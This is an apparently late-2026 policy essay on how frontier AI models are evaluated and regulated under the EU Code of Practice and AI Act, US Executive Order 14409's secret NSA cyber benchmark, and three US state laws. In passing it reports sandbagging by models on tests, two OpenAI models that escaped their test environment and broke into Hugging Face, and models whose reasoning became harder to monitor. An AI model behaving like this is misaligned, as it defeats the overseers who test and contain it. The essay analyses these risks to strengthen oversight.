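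The scale has no natural zero, so an old benchmark, WinoGrande, was given a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year. The index was still in use in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on it, as Mowshowitz reports. OpenAI has adopted a version too, since *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" among the contents of the company's latest system card.

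A single score for overall ability hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test with images. A regulator would therefore need a separate scale for each danger. These scales would be hard to build because far fewer models have taken the specialised tests, which leaves less overlap to connect the tests.

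Old and new tests also have to be linked at the right time. A test on which every model scores almost zero distinguishes between them as poorly as a saturated one. Ho and colleagues suspect that this led them to overestimate the difficulty of their newest benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what AI services cost relative to their quality, links older and newer models through benchmarks that cover both periods and still separate recent models. Only ten benchmarks qualified. A regulator should therefore introduce a new test while the old one still works, and run both for a while.

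Leaked questions can distort the whole scale. Suppose the models used for the comparison have an ability of 1, which should give them 73 per cent on the old test. Because they have seen some of the answers, they score 88 per cent, and the testers estimate their ability as 2. If the models then get half of the new questions right, the testers will rate the new test's difficulty as 2 when it should be 1. Every later model will seem one unit more capable than it is, even if its developer never saw any of the questions. The old questions that connect the two tests therefore need at least as much protection as the new ones.

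## The EU Code of Practice and the start of enforcement, 2025 to 2026

Developers who must evaluate a model under Article 55 still have no official standard, so most of the large ones rely on the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), published on 10 July 2025. It sets out ten commitments on safety and security for companies with a systemic-risk model.

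Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 organisations have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, and the Code states that signing does not prove compliance.

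Under the Code, the developer assesses its own model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the AI Office. It does not need anyone's approval before release. Suppose, for example, that a developer plans to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027.

### The framework and the list of risks

The developer first needs a safety framework, similar to the policies Anthropic and OpenAI already had. For each main risk, it defines measurable tiers of capability and describes the safeguards required at each tier. At least one tier must be higher than anything the model has reached, so a developer whose model passes the top tier must add a new one. The framework must also forecast when the developer will first have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached.

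The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office a copy. If our developer used all the time allowed before release, it would approve the framework on 15 February and the AI Office would receive it on 22 February, a week before the launch. The large companies already have frameworks, though, so the AI Office should usually know most of the contents much earlier.

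Next comes the list of risks. Four are compulsory:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and describe scenarios in which each could lead to harm. This partly solves the problem of a fixed list missing new dangers, but it depends on the developer's willingness to give itself more work. The developer must, however, take into account any relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

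### Testing the model

Samwald and colleagues let the developer choose its test methods, such as benchmarks, red-teaming or uplift studies, as long as they suit the model and the risk. The developer must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

The Code requires tests to be rigorous, with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and gives examples of good evidence for each. For internal validity, the examples are large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of transcripts and precautions against training on test data. Developers can support external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, and reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office their data, code and elicitation methods. The Code sets no minimum sample size, so one developer could claim rigour after asking a model 100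 questions and another after asking 10,000.

The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in their own scenarios. If a scenario involves criminals who can fine-tune a model, the testers must fine-tune it too. They must also match the tools and software that customers are expected to use. A developer that tested only with a plain setup could easily break this rule, as OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 suggests. Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

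Test teams need enough time, computing power and staff, including engineers who can fix bugs that make a model look less capable. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum testing time for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, teams must also get access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

### Outside testers and the exemption for similar models

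Independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the developer, with access, information and time similar to the developer's own. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for their management, and the developer does not control their conclusions.

A developer can go without outside evaluators if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, had recommended a similar four-week search. If our developer needs four weeks to find evaluators and they need four weeks to test, it has to start looking by 4 January. A developer that finds none must explain this in its report and treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. That should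 discourage half-hearted searches, although the developer decides how much weight to give the uncertainty.

The other exemption is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code came out, or have completed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of it, so it will normally choose one of its own models. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

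1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to make it materially more dangerous.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. The company can avoid much of the work for the smaller two if it shows that the largest is safe and gives them similar safeguards. That seems sensible, since outside testers have little time and should spend it on the most capable model.

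The exemption is riskier when a developer uses it for one generation after another. If each of five successive models scores one percentage point higher than the one before, and the developer calls each gain minor, the fifth is five points above the original reference. McCaslin and colleagues warned of this ratcheting effect. The Code seems to allow it, because each model must complete the assessment before it can serve as the next reference, but can do so without outside testers. A simple remedy would be to accept as references only models that external evaluators have tested, which would also exclude many models from before July 2025.

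If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious danger in it, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### The decision, the report and the release

The developer now compares the results with its own tiers. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model, the model improves later, or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again.

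The Code does not define an acceptable level of risk. The developer must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but can express the estimate in words such as "moderate". One company might therefore release a model that another would hold back, and both could be following the Code.

In the model report, the developer explains the decision to the AI Office. The developer describes the test results, methods and safeguards, provides any available reports by outside evaluators, and must state which foreseeable conditions would undermine the case for release. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. None of the public reports that Reed and colleagues examined contained even a sample question. Developers need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk, so the AI Office should be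 able to check tests that the public cannot.

The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Our developer could then release its model on 1 March and send the detailed test results on 22 March. Under the licensing system that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023, the regulator would have decided before the release whether to allow it.

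Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model qualifies for the exemption, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### What the developer must update, and when

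| What must be renewed | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks | Points chosen by the developer, for example by training compute, time or number of users | None fixed |
| Model report, after a deliberate change to the model | A change that materially undermines the case for its safety, such as new tools or more training | Before the changed version goes on the market |
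| Model report, after other events | A serious incident, a new kind of use, or much better test methods, if they undermine the case for safety | A "reasonable amount of time" |
| Model report, as a routine | The model is among the developer's most capable on the market | Every six months, with exceptions |
| Review of the framework | Reason to believe that it is inadequate or that the developer is not following it | Without such a reason, every 12 months |
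| The Code | None stated in the safety chapter | None stated in the safety chapter |

Developers run the lighter tests throughout development, and these tests do not have to meet the full standard of rigour. Unlike Anthropic's first policy, the Code sets no fixed interval for them. Each developer chooses its own trigger points but must describe and justify them in its framework.

Our developer's first routine report would be due by 1 September 2027. The developer could skip the report if the model had not changed, if it was going to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model was similarly safe to a reference model for every risk. A company that releases a better model every few months may rarely have to write a routine report, because each new model needs its own report anyway. Older models no longer need six-monthly reports once they are not among the company's most capable.

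The rule about events therefore matters more for old models. If outsiders find a way to make a model much better at hacking, the developer has to reassess it, however old it is. The developer can only do this if it notices the change, so the Code also requires developers to monitor how people use their models, for example through user feedback, public forums and known malware.

In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, so that developers would know when to expect changes. They would allow emergency updates in very rare cases, and they asked the AI Office to publish guidance between reviews. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of software tasks that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold between reviews two years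 apart.

### How "state of the art" raises the requirement

The Code can work even if reviews are slow, because many of its rules require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time. The state of the art goes beyond this, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. Whenever researchers find a better way to test a model, the requirement rises without an amendment to the Code.

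For example, a developer testing for hacking skills in July 2026 could reasonably have argued for using ExploitBench. By September that test was saturated, but the harder ExploitGym was not. A developer that relied on ExploitBench alone in October would probably have fallen short of the Code, even though its wording had not changed. A major improvement in test methods can also require a new report on a model already on the market.

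The definition also stops developers from keeping the requirement low by all doing little, as they could if the Code required only common practice.

The disadvantage is that the Code does not specify who decides when a new method has become the state of the art, or how long developers have to adopt it. A method from a single new paper may be at the forefront of research and still turn out to be wrong. The Code probably does not require a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues for every new model, because it calls for effort in proportion to the risk and accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule the risk out. But a developer may only find out that it has misjudged what the Code requires when the AI Office objects. It must keep a record of why it chose its methods in case the AI Office asks.

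Official guidance helps a little. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), NAAIMES, whose members include the EU, completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026. However, the Code ranks best practice below the state of the art, so even a developer that follows the guide closely cannot be sure it has done enough. The AI Office could publish a dated list of the methods it considers state of the art and give developers a few months to adopt each addition.

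Some of the less technical rules also need explaining. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk.

### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

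The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself if a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also start with a "structured dialogue" to ask about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

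Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, the Commission can ask for any access that suits the purpose of an evaluation, including more than the developer's own employees have. This can include the source code, the computers that run the model, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. It sets a deadline and can specify how fast the connection must be, so that a developer can't comply by offering one too slow for proper tests.

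The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off logging that could record the tests, as far as needed to protect them. Otherwise the developer could collect the questions and train its next model on them. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, also worried that a developer could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour during them.

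The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. Uuk pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. Because so few people are qualified to evaluate AI models, Uuk proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, as long as they cut their current ties, and tightening the rules afterwards.

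The final version includes some of Uuk's other requests. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt. But the Regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation and does not require the Commission to publish even a summary of its findings, so the public may never learn how a model performed in an official test.

The Commission's strongest power is to impose interim measures, which can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. It can use them in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, and it needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that on first examination the developer appears to have broken the Act.

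A model can thus be released without approval. The Commission can still stop it, but may not learn of a problem in time. Before our developer's launch on 1 March, the AI Office might have only the framework and a notification that the model exists, because the test results are not due until release. To block the launch, the Commission would probably need a tip from a whistleblower, an earlier request for information or its own evaluation. For most models, it is more likely to act after release, which is too late for an open-weight model because downloaded copies cannot be recalled.

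### The first four months

In July 2026, before the new powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

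The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went to providers of general-purpose models, and that those with systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which companies received them.

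The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. By early December, as far as is publicly known, the Commission had not evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered an interim measure or fined a provider of a general-purpose model.

Meanwhile, the AI Office was working out who should count as a good external evaluator. At an online workshop on 15 July with experts from 19 organisations, it proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from 21 October, reports positive feedback, concerns, and suggestions for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office may still change its views as the field develops.

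Such scores could settle arguments that the Code leaves open. For example, a small testing group that gets most of its income from one developer is hardly independent, but nobody has set the percentage at which a group stops being independent. The scores would apply to evaluators whom developers hire. The AI Office excluded its own Article 92 experts from the workshop's scope, according to the European Commission's June *Call for participants* (2026).

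On 27 November, the AI Office announced another workshop, for January 2027, on "embedded evaluations". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Embedded evaluators could see models that the company uses only internally. They could also see which tests it decided not to run, which an evaluator who had only four weeks with a finished model would probably miss.

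The AI Office asked how long such evaluators should stay, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their reports. It also raised the possibility of rotation and cooling-off periods. These precautions make sense because evaluators who work beside a company's staff for a year may start to share the staff's assumptions or hope for a job there.

If the AI Office concludes that embedded evaluation is the state of the art, the Office could argue that the Code already requires developers to allow it for some risks. Developers would then face a new duty without any revision of the Code. It would be fairer to announce such a large change in advance.

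### Objections on cost and secrecy

Developers could object to the time and money that testing requires. OpenAI released four major versions of GPT within a year. If each needed 20 business days of testing, each team would spend 80 business days on it, nearly a third of the working year. The developer also has to pay for computing power, outside experts and reports, and a delayed launch may cost it much more than any of these.

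The Code reduces this burden by letting developers reuse earlier assessments that are still valid, cover several related models in one report and test small models lightly. Smaller companies can write less detailed reports. Testing can also overlap with the last stages of training. For a company that can afford to train one of the world's most capable models, a month of testing is a modest expense compared with the harm it is meant to prevent.

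Secrecy is a more difficult problem, because each additional person with access to the weights makes a leak more likely. Switching off the logs could also make it harder for a developer to notice an intruder using an evaluator's account.

Advocates of deeper access argue that testing a model only through its answers can miss too much. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares this kind of testing to doing biology without a microscope. Uuk cites METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging". An evaluator who can examine a model's reasoning and internal workings has a better chance of noticing that it is deliberately underperforming.

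Regulation 2026/1755 requires experts to protect confidential information, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. The safest option would usually be a secure room at the company, as Paskov and colleagues suggested. The Regulation allows this but does not require it. The Commission could also let the developer keep ordinary security logs of who connects and when, and turn off only the logs that record test questions and answers.

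### Objections to self-assessment

Critics object that developers still decide too much. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies present value judgements as technical findings. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model was able to help but unwilling. This is cautious, since it errs towards overstating the model's abilities, but another company could count refusals as failures. OpenAI also released the model although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's good behaviour as a safeguard.

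In Martino Lena's third example, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. The company may have made both decisions in good faith, but the public had to depend on its goodwill.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements. Each company would have to state what it decided at each point and why. The AI Office could then compare companies and question the outliers, without prescribing one right answer.

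Defenders of the Code can reply that it already covers much of this. A model report must explain how the developer scored its tests and chose its evaluators, and the Code lists a decline in how well humans can read a model's reasoning as an example of information to include. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that external evaluations and published summaries address long-standing worries about companies assessing themselves. But the full reports go only to the AI Office, and each company can organise its explanations differently. A common list would make the reports much easier to compare with little extra work. It would also make bad decisions easier to notice, though it would not prevent them.

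According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed a more direct check: placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. That would need many more skilled staff than the EU has. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They urged the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which approached leading researchers directly, paid them much more than usual government salaries and hired them quickly.

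## Secret tests and state laws in the United States, 2026

The US government tests generative AI models before release. Participation is voluntary, the benchmark is classified, and the government has shown its procedure only to companies that might take part. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, is public and describes how developers should test their models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish how they assess their models.

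### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about protecting government networks, hospitals and banks from cyberattacks. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave a group of senior officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary procedure for early access.

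The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The order contains no figure for compute or a test score.

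Under the access procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure, such as local utilities, before attackers can use the model. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

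The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could give the US government access to a model for only a weekend and still be acting within the order. The EU's Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O’Brien) collects comments from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, Theo Bearman urges agencies to use the full 30 days, because outside evaluators with too little time have struggled to reach firm conclusions.

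Bearman also wants clear expectations about what companies do with the findings, but the order sets none. A developer could learn that its model is very good at breaking into power stations and still release it the next day. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

That bar limits only Section 3, and the government used other powers the same month. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. A developer considering declining a voluntary test will remember this. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*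 (2026) suggests that lawmakers consider how such measures affect companies' compliance.

The same briefing warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if a major developer stays out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The criteria are narrow in that they cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice grow a virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside them. Bearman would add biology, other weapons and automated AI research. O'Brien wants the NSA to examine models that companies never intend to release, because developers often use their strongest models internally first.

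### A finished framework that few people have seen

The White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many observers expected to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration was not going to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

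A day later, companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft sent staff to Washington to review the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process would get the details. However, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. This would spare small developers some work, but an open model cannot be recalled if it turns out to be dangerous.

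Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". There is no sign that the White House had published it by early December.

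The public knows more about a separate agreement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported on 30 September that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan that includes independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force set deadlines for the plan's main goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The agreement is not legally binding, so the deadline will work only if the companies care what the White House thinks of them, which they probably do after the export controls.

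### Who tests first, Washington or London?

The order doesn't define "other trusted partners", which soon caused trouble abroad. In August nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could qualify. Britain's AI Security Institute had for years tested leading American models before release, by agreement with the companies.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. A senior US official said one reason was that "they're American companies", and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it did not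 give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release.

The administration changed its mind within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times based on the Telegraph, said on 12 October that developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

The American reason has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in US government software, each extra tester is one more place from which the model or the flaws could leak. But testing in sequence is slow. If each government needs 30 days, testing one after the other delays release by 60 days, while testing at the same time delays it by 30. With billions of dollars at stake, a developer facing the longer delay may well skip the British test.

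A second tester can also catch the first one's mistakes. In 2024 Singapore's maths score for Llama 3.1 rose by more than six points after its team compared notes with the American and British institutes and fixed its setup. If Singapore had been the only tester, it might never have noticed the problem. This kind of check is more important for a classified benchmark than for a public one, because so few people can look for mistakes in a classified benchmark.

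### What secrecy protects and what it hides

There is a good argument for keeping a cyber test secret. In a realistic test, a model might have to break into software with real, unpatched flaws, so publishing the test would give criminals a list of targets. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, and a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't train a model to score just below it.

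Secrecy also makes updates quick. ExploitBench was saturated within about two months in 2026, less time than the EU normally needs to pass a delegated act. Under the US order, the NSA can change its test and the Director can move the threshold without a public draft, a period for objections or a vote.

The same freedom allows the NSA to leave an outdated test in place. The order calls on officials to "maintain" the benchmark but sets no date for a review. Hidden questions can saturate like any others, and the public could not find out if every new model now passed the NSA's test. The EU's compute threshold, by contrast, is public, so anyone can see that it has not changed.

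Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could trace its low ARC-AGI-3 score to problems in the official software because it could see how that software worked. If the NSA's software had a similar fault, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and skip the 30-day review, and nobody outside the government would be able to object.

Planning is harder for developers too. A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, but not its score on a test it has never seen. The order reduces this problem by letting developers ask about a model while they are still building it. That helps the large companies that already talk to the government every week. A new company, or one that wasn't invited to the August meeting, may not know there is anything to ask about.

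Much of this secrecy is not needed to protect the questions. The government could publish how many tasks the test has, how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities, how often officials review the threshold and how many models have reached it. These details would not help a hacker or put answers into training data. But the government seems to be publishing less. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that the National Cyber Director told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The site is written for investors and is not a strong source, but the report is consistent with the rest of the policy.

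### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right technical knowledge is in a position to catch errors. The order gives the Director "such a determination", which could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. The federation reads it as both, and the order does not provide for anyone outside government to check either decision.

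The federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that a utility or a bank could tell whether it qualifies.

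This proposal is sensible and would keep the questions secret. Its weakness is that the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would also appoint and pay the assessors. They would be independent of OpenAI but much less independent of the official whose work they were checking. I expect they would catch a badly configured test more reliably than a threshold that someone had moved for political reasons.

 

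The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, may face political pressure. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) mentions concerns about the centre's independence.

Supporters of the order can point out that the NSA knows more about breaking into computers than almost any university or company, and that much of that knowledge is secret. Officials also built the scheme in 60 days, while the EU's first harmonised standard for AI took nearly three and a half years. Rosen regards the classified benchmarks and the process for identifying covered models as important steps towards a more systematic approach. While testing a model during the 30 days, the government can also use it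 to find and repair flaws in its own systems.

These arguments strongly support letting the NSA write and run the test, but they give much less reason to prevent somebody else from checking it.

### Three states that rely on publication

The federal government has tried to discourage state laws on AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Trump argued that companies need one central source of approval and can't go to California, New York and other states separately. Illinois still passed its law seven months after the order.

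California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure, and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

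By the day it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its assessment, including the results and how far it used outside evaluators. It chooses the tests and sets the thresholds itself, so the duty to test is only as demanding as its own framework. A developer breaks the law if it skips thorough biology tests that it promised, but it can comply by promising only a quick benchmark and running it.

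The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. Companies can therefore replace a saturated test without waiting for politicians, but they can also weaken a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, as long as they publicly explain why.

SB 53 covers two subjects that the federal order leaves out, biological weapons and models used only inside a company. The two regimes could also interfere with each other. California lets developers remove information from their public reports to protect national security, so a company might leave out its cyber results because they are close to what the NSA tests. The public would then learn least about cyber risk, the one danger that the federal government examines.

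*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that a state that acts too early may lock in bad rules, but one that waits for evidence may act too late. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. The researchers think California's early choices will matter for years, especially those about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports.

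They also admit that the checking is the less developed half. California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. A state official who doubts a company's biology results currently has no official test to compare them with.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's office replaced most of it with text close to California's, according to the essay *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. New York kept penalties of up to $3 million and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

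Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

| Law | In force | Who chooses the tests | Outside check | How the definitions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
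| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | Developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | New legislation, after yearly official recommendations |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer | State registration and oversight | New legislation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | The developer | Independent audit every year from 2028 | New legislation |

A yearly audit is better for checking a company's procedures than its models. An auditor who arrived in December might find that most of the year's models had already been replaced. The auditor could still discover that the company had skipped a test or given its staff too little time, and the company would know in advance that such lapses could be discovered. The audits' value will depend on who picks the auditors and how much they rely on the developer for income.

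### California's yearly recommendations

SB 53 has an unusual procedure for keeping its definitions up to date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which contain the law's compute and revenue thresholds. The department reports to the legislature, which can enact, change or ignore the recommendations.

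The law requires the department to consider whether the definitions are simple, whether outsiders can verify them, and whether a company can find out as early as possible, ideally before training, if the law will apply to it. The department must also consider the thresholds in international standards and federal rules.

These criteria favour compute and revenue over the kind of capability score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, because nobody can run a benchmark on a model that doesn't exist yet and a weighted score isn't simple. The department could recommend adding a capability test for models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it would have to argue against much of its brief. It also can't easily align California's definition with the federal one, because the federal threshold for a covered frontier model is classified.

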